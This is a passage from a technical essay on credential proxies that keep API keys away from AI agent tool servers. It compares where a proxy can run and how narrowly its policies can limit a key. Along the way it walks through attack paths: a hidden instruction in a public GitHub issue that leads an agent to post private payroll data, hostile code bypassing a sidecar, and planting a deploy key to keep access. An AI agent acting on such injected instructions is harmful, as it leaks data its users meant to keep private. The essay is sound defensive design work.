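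All 16 checks came out as expected, but they are a small sample that the vendor chose for its own product. The search for secrets relied on suggestive variable names and known token formats, so it could have missed a secret in an unfamiliar format, as the team acknowledges. Storing a dummy secret and searching for its exact value would be a stricter test. The evidence for origin binding is also weaker than it appears, because the call to the intended service failed in one of the team's two experiments. The proxy may not have been attaching a usable credential to any call in that experiment, so the absence of a credential in the echoed requests proves little.

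The third property should be tested against more than the metadata service. For example, Docker's sandboxes by default let programs inside them use the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs logins with the developer's private keys. Sandboxes built from Docker's newest kind of kit have to request this access. If the developer uses SSH with GitHub and the network rules allow the connection, code in the sandbox could push changes to a repository without a GitHub token. The SSH keys stay on the host, so the first property still holds.

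### When adding a header is not enough

Infisical's *You Don't Need an MCP Gateway (Try This Instead)* argues that every path an agent takes ends in an outgoing HTTP or HTTPS request, so the proxy belongs at the network's exit. Most calls to web services do use HTTP or HTTPS, but SSH and most databases don't. Even over HTTPS, many services require authentication other than a fixed value in a header.

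**Keys in query parameters.** The failed call in Kenney and colleagues' experiments went to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic data service. FRED requires its key in the URL, as a query parameter called `api_key`. The proxy was configured to put the key in an `Authorization` header instead, so FRED returned a missing-parameter error, though nothing leaked. For such a service, the proxy has to remove any `api_key` the caller supplied, add the real one to the URL, and keep the full URL out of its logs. As documented, Docker's and Ghosh's proxies put secrets only in headers, so neither would work with FRED.

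**Signed requests.** Amazon's cloud, AWS, never receives the secret key at all. Under its Signature Version 4, the client uses the key to compute a signature for each request and sends only the signature. In simplified form, with HMAC standing for a hash that only someone with the key can compute:

```
signing key = HMAC(secret key; date, region, service)
signature   = HMAC(signing key; method, path, query, headers, hash of body)
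```

AWS checks a request by recalculating its signature and comparing the two. If the tool server signs with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by swapping in the real key because the request doesn't contain the key. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* therefore has the proxy sign the request. Amazon's development kits sign requests automatically, so each one reaches the proxy with an invalid signature that includes the region and service. The proxy reads those two values, discards the signature and computes a valid one with the real key. It has to make any other changes to the request before signing, because changing a signed part afterwards would invalidate the signature.

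The signature can also cover the request body, which is awkward for large uploads. In that mode, the proxy in NVIDIA's agent sandbox holds up to 10 MiB of a request in memory and rejects anything larger, according to *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*. For larger uploads, operators can choose a mode that does not sign the body. A variant of the scheme for requests that span regions uses a key pair, and AWS checks the signature with only the public key, according to its *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests*. The proxy must also support this variant if the tool server needs it.

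If the tool server used an OAuth refresh token itself, it would receive a real access token in the reply. One solution is to keep the whole exchange outside the tool server. In LangSmith's sandboxes, the proxy can get the right header from a service run by the customer, use it, and cache it for a set time. Loganathan explains that the proxy rejects the request if that service fails or returns a malformed response.

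The other solution is to let the client run its usual login and replace the tokens it gets back. Docker's proxy puts placeholders in the login service's reply, then reverses the swap when the client later asks for a refresh. Every successful login returns a secret, so cleaning the reply is necessary here rather than a precaution against careless services. Docker rejects token exchanges over plain HTTP and supports only providers that return the refresh token in a field called `refresh_token`. Kit authors can turn off the replacement, in which case the real tokens enter the sandbox.

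**Client certificates.** Some services require the client to present a certificate during the TLS handshake and prove that it holds the matching private key. This happens before any HTTP headers are sent, so the proxy can't authenticate by adding a header. It has to hold the certificate and key and complete the handshake with the service itself, while the tool server connects to the proxy as usual. If the tool server uses the proxy as its base URL, or the proxy intercepts TLS, the proxy already makes its own connection to the service, and adding a client certificate is mostly a matter of configuration. This doesn't work if the proxy tunnels the traffic without decrypting it.

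The proxy could also let the tool server make the connection itself and only produce the signature that authenticates it. SSH agents work this way. Programs in a Docker sandbox can request a signature from the developer's SSH agent but cannot copy the private key. But a proxy that only signs cannot monitor what the program does after it logs in.

A client with certificate pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key for a service, even if the machine trusts other authorities, so it rejects the proxy's substitute certificate. The proxy can pass the connection through without decrypting it, but then it can't add a credential or clean the reply, as Permit.io's *Connecting Agents* says of its own "passthrough" mode. For the proxy to do either, the operator has to configure the client to accept the proxy's certificate or give it a base URL that it will accept. If neither is possible, some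 other program has to make the call. Giving the client the real key would make the connection work, but would end the isolation for that service.

**Database protocols.** A PostgreSQL client logs in once, in the database's own protocol, and sends any number of queries over the same connection. In the usual login method, the database sends a challenge and the client uses the password to compute the answer. The password itself never crosses the network, so, as with AWS, the proxy has nothing to replace. Instead, the proxy has to use the database's protocol to accept the tool server's connection, log in to the database with the real password, and pass queries and results back and forth. A proxy that understands only HTTP can't do this. Ghosh's proxy, for example, can pass a raw connection to a listed host and port but doesn't add a password to it.

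If no proxy exists for a protocol, the authenticated call can move out of the tool server. Anthropic's guide describes a Git tool that passes the agent's commands to a separate program on the host, which logs in to the repository. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a general version, a trusted local program that makes HTTP calls and runs SSH actions on the agent's behalf. The agent asks for an action in a fixed format and never opens the connection itself. This avoids TLS interception and works for any protocol, but someone has to write and maintain code for each kind of action.

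## Where should the process that holds the secrets run?

A credential proxy protects a key only if code in the tool server cannot read the proxy's memory or files. That depends on where the proxy runs, which can be anywhere from another account on the same laptop to somebody else's data centre. Credential proxies are also easily confused with gateways, which may leave the key in the tool server.

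### Gateways and credential proxies

A gateway stands between the agent and its tool servers, and a credential proxy stands between the tool server and the outside service:

```
agent -> gateway -> tool server -> credential proxy -> GitHub's API
```

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends a gateway for organisations whose staff connect agents to many servers. All MCP messages pass through the gateway, so it can identify the user, log each call, block tools that the user's role does not permit and mask personal data in the results. Ngiam works for MintMCP, which sells such a gateway, but the paper acknowledges the drawbacks. Every tool call takes an extra hop, somebody has to run and monitor the gateway, and agents lose their tools if it fails and there is no spare. The researchers did not measure the added delay.

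When the developer's assistant requests issue 42, a gateway receives the call to `issue_read` with its arguments and can refuse it. If the gateway allows the call, the tool server adds the token and sends GitHub a request that does not pass through the gateway. A malicious dependency in the server can still copy or use the token without making a tool call that the gateway could inspect.

A credential proxy would take the token out of the server, but it has less context. It receives a web request for issue 42 and may have no information about which user or tool was behind it. An organisation that wants both kinds of control needs both components.

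Gateways and credential proxies are easy to confuse because both hold secrets. Docker's MCP gateway runs on the developer's machine and shares a credential store with Docker's credential proxy. The gateway uses its secrets to log in to MCP servers on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives them. But those secrets only open the connection to the MCP server. If that server needs another key for the service behind it, the gateway doesn't hide that key from the server.

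Errico and colleagues want tool servers to run in containers that inherit no credentials from the machine. But they do not describe a component that adds credentials after a request has left the server, so a server that calls an outside API would still need its own token. A useful test of any product is whether the real key would appear in a dump of the tool server's memory.

### Inside the same process

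*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language for agents that hides credentials from the programs written in it. To use the payment service Stripe, a program requests access and gets back a handle, a value containing only the name "stripe". Turn does not let the program convert the handle to text, save it as JSON or pass it to a tool that prints. When the program makes a web request with the handle, Turn's runtime, which executes the program, reads the real token from the environment variable `TURN_IDENTITY_STRIPE_TOKEN` and adds it to the request.

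This keeps the token out of the model's context, since the model cannot make a program print a value that the program does not have. But the program and the runtime share one operating-system process, and the token is in that process's environment. Turn protects against text control but not process control, because an attacker who gets code running outside the language's rules, for example through a compromised library in the runtime, can read the token.

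Kizito reports that this protection passed all four tests. The handle printed as `<identity stripe>`, the program's memory held only the provider's name, Turn never marked the handle as an uncertain value, and two requests for the same provider returned independent handles. Kizito set out to learn whether the protection holds against a hostile program, but none of the tests ran one.

Turn's standard library lets programs with permission read environment variables, so it would be worth testing whether such a program could read the one that holds the token. Kizito describes no origin binding, so it would also be worth testing whether the runtime would attach the Stripe token to a request for an attacker's server.

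The same gap affects Turn's adapters for model providers. These run as WebAssembly, a format that confines code to its own memory, and have no direct access to the network or the environment. An adapter writes a request with a blank where the key belongs, and the runtime fills in the key and sends the request. The adapter also chooses the address, so Kizito's conclusion that adapters cannot leak credentials is true only if the runtime checks the address.

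### Under another user account

Operating systems normally prevent a process from reading another user's private files or the memory of another user's processes. An operator can therefore create an account for the proxy alone and store the key in a file that only this account can open.

The tool server can then contact the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on one machine. On Linux, the proxy can get the connecting user and process IDs from the kernel. Hostile code in another account cannot copy that identity the way it could copy a token. If the proxy listens on a local network port instead, any program on the machine can usually connect, so the proxy needs another way to identify its callers.

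This approach needs no containers and hardly any extra memory, but administrators can read everything. A local tool server usually runs with all the developer's permissions, and many developers can become administrators on their own laptops with a single command. Hostile code in the tool server may only have to wait for the developer to enter a password before it can read the proxy's memory.

If only the proxy moves to another account, the tool server can still read the developer's browser cookies, SSH keys and other files. It is better to give the tool server a restricted account too, although the developer then has to share the project files it needs.

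### In a Kubernetes sidecar

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, uses pods, which are groups of one or more containers that always run together on the same machine. In the sidecar design, the tool server and the credential proxy are two containers in one pod. How well this protects the key depends on what the two containers share.

Each container has its own files and environment variables, except for folders that the operator mounts in both. Kubernetes stores keys in objects called Secrets, and the operator can make a Secret available to the proxy's container alone.

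**Processes** in each container are listed separately unless the operator sets `shareProcessNamespace` to true, according to Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-495*. With that setting, every container in the pod can see the others' processes, according to Kubernetes' guide *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, which suggests the setting for troubleshooting containers that have no shell. Only ordinary Linux permissions then protect the proxy's environment variables and files, and the tool server may be able to read them if both containers run as the same user. The guide's example pod also gives one container `SYS_PTRACE`, a privilege for inspecting other processes. That is reasonable for debugging, but granting it to a tool server's container could expose the key.

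**The network** is common to the whole pod by default, as are some other means of communication between processes, such as shared memory. Red Hat explains that containers in a pod have one IP address and can reach each other over localhost, so the proxy cannot tell its callers apart by address. If the operator adds a third container, for example to collect logs, that container can also use the developer's GitHub token unless the proxy requires proof of identity.

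The proxy and the tool server share an address, which also limits what a network policy can do. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy sets which addresses a pod may connect to, and it applies to the whole pod. An operator who lets the proxy reach GitHub therefore also lets the tool server connect to GitHub directly, and the tool server could then upload data there with an attacker's own key.

There are two ways to fix this. A setup container that runs before the others can install firewall rules that let only the proxy's user ID send traffic out of the pod. This works if the tool server runs under a different user ID and can't switch users or change the firewall. The other way, which is easier to check, is to give the proxy its own pod. Each pod then has its own address and policy, so the tool server's policy can allow connections only to the proxy.

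A network policy also has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, written for the company's agent sandbox, advises operators to verify this enforcement and to restrict who can change the policies and the labels on pods, since a policy selects its pods by label.

**The service account** is the identity a pod uses to talk to Kubernetes' own API, and all containers in the pod share it. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for the account in a file in every container. A new account can do very little, so the token is often harmless. But if an operator gives the account permission to read Secrets so that the proxy can fetch its keys, the tool server can use the same token to get the real key from Kubernetes without attacking the proxy. Permission to create pods is nearly as dangerous,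 because an attacker could start a new pod that mounts the Secret.

The operator can turn off the automatic token for the pod. If the proxy needs one, the operator can mount it in the proxy's container only. A pod with these precautions looks roughly like this, with the container images left out:

```
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: tool-server
    securityContext:
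      runAsUser: 20001
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
  - name: credential-proxy
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 20002
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: github-token, mountPath: /secrets, readOnly: true}
  volumes:
  - name: github-token
    secret: {secretName: github-token}
```

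Only the proxy mounts the Secret. The containers run under different user IDs and without special privileges, and `shareProcessNamespace` is not set, so it defaults to false. The user IDs are high because NVIDIA warns that a process gets every permission its numeric ID has on mounted files and devices, and that low numbers often coincide with system accounts. This configuration does not restrict the network, which still needs one of the two fixes above.

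Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, and no pod setting changes that. A serious kernel flaw could therefore let code in the tool server read the proxy's memory.

### The healthcare fleet in *Caging the Agents*

*Caging the Agents*, by Saikat Maiti, at first appears to report on such sidecars in use. According to its abstract, he developed and deployed the architecture for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, and the paper presents results from 90 days. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud.

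However, the sidecar was only the target design during the period the paper covers. Maiti calls the Kubernetes architecture, which includes the sidecars, the "current migration target" and writes that it closes remaining gaps in the virtual machine deployment. In his comparison of successive machine images, the newest, dated 9 March 2026, keeps credentials in `.env` files. The proxy sidecar appears only under the Kubernetes target.

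An audit on 11 March fits this reading. It found 12 keys in one agent's `.bashrc`, a script that runs when a shell starts, including a GitHub personal access token and credentials for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Another agent's `.bashrc` contained a Bedrock key, and two configuration files were readable by every user on their machines. If the sidecars had already taken over the keys, the audit should not have found them there.

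The 90-day figure is also doubtful, because the first machine image is dated 3 February 2026 and the paper is dated March, at most 56 days later.

The paper is therefore good evidence that keys end up scattered across real machines, but it does not test the sidecar. The audit agent fixed all four serious findings the same day by deleting keys from the shell files and tightening file permissions. It backed up the shell files first, and the backups presumably still contain the keys. Maiti does not report replacing any of the keys.

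The target design would also have the network problem described above. Its allowlists apply to whole pods, and the one for research and development agents includes `api.anthropic.com`, so code in the agent's container could bypass the sidecar and repeat the upload attack used against Claude Cowork. Maiti writes that the agent container has no credentials, but the allowlist for audit agents includes Google's metadata service, and an audit agent's container might be able to request credentials from it.

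Maiti also plans to run the agents under gVisor, which handles a container's system calls itself to shield the machine's kernel. He says this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. gVisor makes it harder to escape to the machine, but on Kubernetes it puts a pod's containers in the same sandbox, so it adds no barrier between the agent and the sidecar.

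### Outside the container or virtual machine

Instead of placing the proxy beside the tool server, a developer can confine the tool server and keep the proxy outside. Docker does this for coding agents. The agent runs in a sandbox, and the proxy runs on the developer's machine, with the keys in the operating system's keychain. Linux machines without a keychain, such as many servers, store the keys in a file that other programs under the same account can read. Code in the sandbox cannot open that file unless the developer has shared its folder with the sandbox.

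Shared folders can also let hostile code run outside the sandbox. Instead of storing a key, Docker's proxy can get it by running a command on the developer's machine, such as `gh auth token`, which prints the GitHub token. If that command uses a script in a project folder that the sandbox can write to, hostile code can change the script before the machine runs it. Docker therefore starts these commands in a new temporary folder and tells users to keep helper programs out of folders that a sandbox can change.

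Docker makes the usual kind of stored key available to all sandboxes by default, but it can restrict a key to one sandbox. A developer who uses one sandbox for work and another for trying out unknown software should restrict the work keys to the work sandbox.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, moved its proxy farther from the agent during 2026. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the design as of May, when a supervisor component ran inside every sandbox, handled credentials and network rules, and started the agent as a restricted process. The drawback on Kubernetes was that the agent's container had to have the Linux privileges the supervisor needed, as NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* explains.

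In July 2026, Red Hat (2026) pointed out that OpenShell's restrictions depended on the Linux kernel, and that the supervisor and its proxy shared that kernel with the agent. An attacker who exploited a memory-corruption flaw in the kernel could bypass all of the restrictions.

In the newer design, described in NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the supervisor always runs outside the sandbox. With Docker and Podman, it runs in its own container, and the agent's container has no network connection and reaches the supervisor through a Unix socket. On Kubernetes, the supervisor runs in its own pod, which avoids the sidecar's problem with network policies. If the agent is in a virtual machine, the supervisor runs as a process on the host, and the virtual machine has no network device, only a direct channel to the supervisor.

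This fully answers Red Hat's objection only for virtual machines, which have their own kernels. An attacker in a virtual machine would have to break out of it before attacking the supervisor. Containers on the same machine still share a kernel, and so do pods if Kubernetes places them on the same machine.

OpenShell identifies callers in more detail than the other designs here. The private channel identifies the sandbox, and a component inside the sandbox reports which program made each request. According to NVIDIA, the operator lists the programs that may contact each destination. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program's file when it first encounters the program, and refuses requests if the file later changes.

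This could stop hostile code from using `curl` on a connection reserved for the GitHub tool server. It does not stop a malicious dependency, which runs inside the approved program. It is also less precise for servers written in Python, because OpenShell identifies the program as the Python interpreter, which may be running any script.

### On another machine

If the proxy runs on another machine, even an administrator of the tool server's machine cannot read the key. Loganathan describes such a service, which LangChain runs for its LangSmith sandboxes. Customers can store keys in their workspace settings or mark a header as write-only, in which case LangSmith encrypts the value and its API never returns it.

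A central proxy makes keys easier to replace. Errico and colleagues note that if a whole company shares one token, replacing it means changing every user's configuration, which is impractical for large teams. With a central proxy, the operator replaces the token in one place.

But callers are harder to identify when the proxy runs on a different machine, because it can't use the local kernel to check who is calling. LangChain controls its sandboxes' network, so its proxy can identify callers by where their requests come from. An operator whose tool servers run in several places usually has to give each one a token or certificate to present to the proxy. An attacker who controls a tool server's machine can copy these, so the operator should also restrict which machines can connect, as Infisical advises for its own proxy.

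The other drawbacks are an extra network hop, a service that has to stay up for the tools to work, and the need to trust whoever runs it.

### Choosing a placement

Each row of the table lists a level of control that is enough for an attacker to copy the key. In every row, an attacker with less control may still be able to use the key without copying it.

| Placement | Boundary | How the proxy recognises the caller | What lets an attacker copy the key | Cost |
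|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process (Turn) | Rules of the programming language | By the handle the program presents | Process control | Programs have to be written in Turn |
| Another user account | Operating-system permissions | By user ID, over a Unix socket | Machine control, which may be easy to get on a laptop | Low; an administrator has to set it up |
| Sidecar | Separate containers in one pod | Any process in the pod can call, unless the proxy asks for proof | Machine control or a kernel flaw; process control if the pod's settings are careless | One more container per pod, and several settings to maintain |
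| Separate container or pod (OpenShell) | Separate containers with separate networks | By private channel and calling program | Machine control, or a kernel flaw if both are on one machine | One more container or pod, unless several sandboxes share a supervisor |
| Host process outside a virtual machine (OpenShell) | The virtual machine | By private channel and calling program | Control of the host, for instance after escaping the virtual machine | A virtual machine for each sandbox; care with shared folders |
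| Remote service (LangSmith) | A separate machine | By network path, token or certificate | Control of the proxy's machine or its administrator's account | An extra hop, a service to keep running, and trust in its operator |

On a developer's laptop, the best choice is to run the tool server in a virtual machine and the proxy outside it. Running the proxy under a separate account is better than nothing, but the server would still run among the developer's files.

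On Kubernetes, running the proxy in its own pod is usually worth the extra resources. The proxy and the tool server then have separate network addresses and can have separate service accounts, so keeping them isolated doesn't depend on getting every setting in a shared pod right. A sidecar, which shares the tool server's pod, is a reasonable second choice for a team that checks those settings automatically. If an attacker might take over the whole machine, the proxy has to run on a different one, unless the operator uses hardware that hides memory even from administrators.

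## How narrowly can the proxy limit what a key is used for?

Even a well-placed proxy only stops an attacker from copying a key, not from using it. Suppose the proxy adds the developer's token to every request for `api.github.com`, and hostile code takes over a tool server that only needs to read issues. For as long as the code can reach the proxy, it can do anything the token allows, including reading all the private repositories the token covers and merging changes into them.

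The proxy sees each request before it adds the token, so it could refuse any that the tool server has no reason to make. This would apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Designers of much older systems faced the same problem, and their experience is a good guide to which limits help.

### Older systems that hold keys for other programs

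SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines, has had something like a credential proxy for thirty years. Ylönen (1996), in *SSH*, describes the original SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), now called `ssh-agent`, which answers login requests without giving out the user's private keys. Users can also forward the connection to the agent, so that programs on a remote machine can log in to further machines while the keys stay on the user's own machine. The paper also describes an early form of the placeholder, in which SSH left a fake access code for graphical programs on the remote machine and replaced it with the real one when a program connected back to the user's screen.

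Forwarding turned out to be dangerous. Miller (2022), in *SSH agent restriction*, explains that `ssh-agent` could not tell a forwarded request from a local one, so an attacker who controlled the remote machine had full use of the keys. Bernat, in *Safer SSH agent forwarding*, cites a 2019 break-in at the chat project Matrix, in which the attacker took over a build machine and waited for a developer to log in with forwarding switched on. When one did, the attacker used the forwarded connection to install their own key on other servers. That key turned up on 19 machines and let the attacker log in without the developer's key, which never leaked.

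Brief use of a key can be enough to gain lasting access, so a credential proxy should first block requests that create new keys, tokens or accounts.

OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, has let users restrict a key to particular hosts and usernames since version 8.9. Before signing a login, `ssh-agent` checks which server the login is for. But according to Corgea's 2026 security notice *Invoking agent constraints dropped when forwarding keys*, the Go programming language's SSH library silently dropped these restrictions when it passed a key to a remote agent, which could then use the key without them. The corrected library sends the restrictions along, and its own key store now rejects any key whose restrictions it doesn't support. A credential proxy should likewise reject keys with restrictions it doesn't support.

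Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, attached the limits to the key itself. Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002), in *Security in Plan 9*, describe factotum, a program that holds a user's keys and carries out logins for other programs. They define a key as a secret together with a description of where it applies. A mail password, for example, looks like this:

```
proto=apop server=x.y.com user=gre !password='open sesame'
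```

The exclamation mark shows which part factotum keeps secret. The rest is readable text because the designers wanted users to see what their keys were for.

A credential proxy needs the same kind of record and must also enforce it. In factotum, the server name stored with a mail password only helped the mail program select the right key. The program opened the connection itself and relayed the login messages between factotum and the server, so a hostile program could presumably have used responses computed from the password with a different server. A proxy that makes the connection itself, as most of those described so far do, doesn't have to trust the caller about the destination.

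To prevent copying, banks have long kept the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that carry out a fixed set of commands. Bond and Anderson (2001) showed in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that a series of valid commands could defeat this protection. One widely used module could make a key for a cash machine by combining two key parts with exclusive-or, an operation that gives all zeros when both inputs are the same. A dishonest programmer could supply one part twice, get a key made of zeros, and have the module encrypt the bank's PIN key with it. Anyone could then decrypt the PIN key and use it to work out any customer's PIN.

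*On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) describes a similar problem in a standard command set for such devices. The command set let one key be allowed to both encrypt other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data. A user could export a protected key in encrypted form, then ask the device to decrypt it as if it were data.

Each of these commands had a legitimate purpose, so anyone writing a policy for a credential proxy has to check what the permitted requests can do together. That gets harder as the number of operations grows. A later bank module had about 150 commands, and Bond and Anderson warned that such versatile systems can make least privilege difficult or impossible to follow. GitHub's API has hundreds of operations.

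### Host, method, path and body

Origin binding, which restricts a secret to its configured service, is the coarsest useful limit. A GitHub token bound this way can still do everything on GitHub that its permissions allow.

The proxy can also restrict the method, the verb at the start of a web request. On most of GitHub's API, GET reads, POST creates, PUT and PATCH change, and DELETE removes. Allowing only GET makes even a token with write access read-only, but hostile code could still read every private repository. Some services accept a header that overrides the method. The proxy has to remove such headers, or the service may treat an apparently harmless request as a deletion.

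The path identifies the object a request concerns. For example, `/repos/example-org/billing/issues/42` contains the owner, the repository and the issue number, so a rule can restrict the token to issues in one repository. This works only if the proxy and the service interpret the path the same way. A path can contain `..`, which means "go up one level", or encoded characters. If the two interpret these differently, a request that the proxy treats as concerning an issue in `billing` could reach something else. The safe approach is to convert each path to a standard form, check that form, and send exactly what passed the check.

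Requests that write data usually have a body too. A request schema specifies which fields the body may contain and what type each must have. Restricting the fields matters because one operation can do several things. For example, GitHub uses the same request to change an issue's title, text, labels and assignees, and to close it. A schema that permits only the `labels` field lets a sorting tool label issues but not close or rewrite them.

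A schema can only check the form of a request. It can require an amount to be a number, but it can't verify that the number is right. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a class of attack in which the attacker supplies false data, such as a value for a sensitive payment field, and the agent uses it in a well-formed request. This attack needs no hidden instructions.

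### One policy and three requests

Suppose the `billing` repository is public and the company also has a private one called `payroll`. The assistant should be able to read issues in both and comment on issues in `billing`. In a made-up format, the policy could look like this:

```
credential: github-token
host: api.github.com
default: deny
limit: 60 requests per hour
allow:
  - GET  /repos/example-org/billing/issues/{number}
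  - GET  /repos/example-org/payroll/issues/{number}
  - POST /repos/example-org/billing/issues/{number}/comments
      body: {"body": text}
      limit: 5 per hour
```

The proxy now receives these requests from the tool server:

```
GET  /repos/example-org/billing/issues/42

POST /repos/example-org/billing/keys
     {"title": "backup", "key": "ssh-ed25519 ..."}

POST /repos/example-org/billing/issues/42/comments
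     {"body": "Salaries from payroll issue 7: ..."}
```

The request to read issue 42 matches a rule, so the proxy adds the token.

The POST to `/keys` would add a deploy key, an SSH key with its own access to the repository. This is the Matrix attack applied to GitHub. The attacker could then access the repository without the proxy, even after the operator had shut down the hijacked tool server. That access would last until someone deleted the deploy key or the token that had created it. GitHub would normally accept this request from a repository administrator, but the proxy refuses it because no rule covers that path.

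The proxy allows the comment because its host, method and path match a rule, its body is a single text field, and the assistant hasn't reached its limit of five comments. But the comment would publish text from a private payroll issue. An outsider could cause this by filing an issue with instructions hidden in it. The tool server would then be a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

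As with the bank modules, the danger comes from combining the two actions. Reading `payroll` publishes nothing, and commenting on `billing` is harmless if the agent has read nothing private. The proxy could record that a session has read from `payroll` and block public comments from then on. That would stop this request, but also a legitimate comment made after an unrelated look at a payroll issue. It would not help if the private text came from a local file, because the agent's local reads don't pass through the proxy.

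The operator could also give up one of the two permissions, which is crude but reliable. If the assistant rarely needs `payroll`, that is probably the right choice.

### Caps and approval

A cap limits the damage without judging individual requests. Bond and Anderson describe an early example in machines that sold prepaid electricity. Suppliers wanted to place these machines with small shops and student unions without risking much if somebody stole or misused one, so the security module inside had a counter. After the machine had sold a set amount of electricity, it stopped working until it received an encrypted message to reload the counter. The distributor typically issued this message after payment.

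But the cap has to count the right thing. One attack on such machines set the electricity price to the lowest possible value. Counting requests has a similar weakness, since one request can return many issues. Under the policy above, 60 requests an hour expose at most 60 issues, because each permitted GET returns a single issue. If the policy also allowed lists of issues, which GitHub delivers in pages of up to 100, the same cap would expose up to 6,000 issues an hour.

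If a service charges for use, the proxy can cap spending, but it has to estimate the price of each request before sending it. The price of a language model call is hard to estimate because it depends partly on the length of the reply. The proxy can reserve the highest possible price against the cap, then correct the figure when the reply arrives. Without the reservation, a program could send hundreds of requests at once, and all of them would pass before the proxy had counted the first.

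The narrowest limit is to have a person approve each request, which factotum supported in 2002. Cox and colleagues recognised that an attacker who got into the machine might be unable to read the keys but could still use factotum to log in. For valuable keys, such as those for bank accounts, the owner could add the attribute `confirm`, which made factotum prompt for approval on the screen before each use.

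OpenSSH has a similar option, but in Miller's experience people seldom use it and attackers can get around it. They can send their request when the user is about to log in somewhere and expects to be asked for confirmation. The confirmation window could not show which server the login was for, so the user could not tell the attacker's request from their own.

A credential proxy can do better because it has the whole request. It can show the developer both the text and the public issue where the assistant wants to post it, and the developer would probably notice the salaries. Asking for confirmation works for requests that are rare and easy to read. Nobody will carefully read 60 confirmations an hour, so rules and caps suit ordinary reads better.

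### CapSeal's temporary permissions

The GitHub policy applies to every request the tool server makes, whatever the agent is working on. CapSeal, the April 2026 design in which a local program makes HTTP calls and runs SSH commands for the agent, adds permissions for individual tasks. The local program, which Jin and colleagues call a broker, is a credential proxy that also constructs the requests.

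A program that wants to use a secret first has to obtain a capability, a permission for one kind of action within stated limits. The agent sees CapSeal as a set of MCP tools, and an adapter passes its calls to the proxy over a Unix socket. Each use goes through six stages:

1. **Registration.** The caller opens a session. The proxy asks the operating system who is at the other end of the socket and ties the session to that identity.
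2. **Capability request.** The caller states its intent, the secret it wants the proxy to use, and the scope, which contains limits such as the host and path.
3. **Policy decision.** The proxy grants the request, denies it or demands further approval. It can leave the decision to an external policy service, and if that service doesn't answer, it denies the request.
4. **Invocation.** The caller sends the handle it received for the capability, together with the content of the request.
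5. **Execution.** The proxy checks the call against the session and the scope, adds the secret, carries out the action and removes credentials from the reply.
6. **Audit.** The proxy adds the event to a log whose entries are cryptographically linked, so that later changes are detectable. It can export a proof that the log is consistent.

Adapted to the running example, a capability request for commenting on issue 42 would look roughly like this:

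```
{"method": "capseal.req_cap",
 "params": {"session_id": "sess_01",
            "intent": "comment_on_issue",
            "cap_type": "HTTP_PROXY",
            "resource": {"secret_id": "GITHUB_TOKEN"},
            "scope": {"method": ["POST"],
                      "host": "api.github.com",
                      "path_template": "/repos/example-org/billing/issues/42/comments",
                      "body_schema_ref": "jtd:IssueComment.v1"}}}
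```

The handle works only in the session and on the connection for which the proxy issued it, so a copy in a log file is useless outside them. It also expires after a set time, allows a limited number of calls, and stops working immediately if revoked.

However, the caller writes the scope, so a hijacked agent can ask for access to every repository and still give its intent as `comment_on_issue`. The protection comes from the policy that decides which scopes to grant, and somebody still has to write it. A handle can grant less than the policy allows. The policy may allow comments anywhere in `billing`, while an agent working on issue 42 holds a handle for that issue alone. If an attacker then takes over the agent, the agent needs a new handle to touch anything else, and the policy can require a person to approve it.

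At this stage, the person approves a comment on issue 42 before anyone has written it, so the approval covers the scope but not the content. To catch the salaries in the comment, the proxy would have to ask for approval again at invocation.

**Replay checks** require each invocation to include a sequence number that must keep rising, a random value that the proxy accepts only once, and a timestamp in milliseconds. The proxy refuses a recorded message that is sent again because it recognises the random value, and it refuses an intercepted message that is delivered much later because the timestamp is too old. These checks are most useful for actions such as payments, where a second copy does harm. They don't hinder hostile code inside the calling process, which can write fresh messages with new numbers.

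For HTTP requests, the proxy checks the method, host and path against the scope, limits the size of the body, allows only listed headers and refuses any authorization header from the caller. It also checks the body against a schema written in JSON Type Definition, a simple language for describing data that can require a field to be text or to have one of a fixed list of values. The schema can't limit the length of free text or require it to match a pattern, so the length of a field such as a comment is limited only by the size limit on the whole body.

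The paper is inconsistent about when this comparison happens. In one passage the proxy adds the secret and then checks the body, but in another a failed check ends the request before the secret is used. Checking first is safer because a fault in the checking code can't expose the secret if the request doesn't contain it yet.

**SSH.** Here the scope contains the host, the username, the beginning of the permitted command, and maximum values for the number of arguments and the size of the output. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the output limit is 2,048 bytes, or about 25 full lines of text. The proxy also compares the server's public key with one stored in the scope, in case an attacker has put another machine behind the same name. (The printed example has only the key type, `ssh-ed25519`, presumably as an abbreviation. A real entry has to identify one particular key.)

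A limit on the beginning of a command works only if the permitted commands are chosen well. Many ordinary programs have options that start other programs, so the operator has to know what the permitted ones can do.

If CapSeal only signed logins, as `ssh-agent` does, it could not limit the commands that follow. OpenSSH's newer restrictions don't limit those commands either, because they only control where a key can log in.

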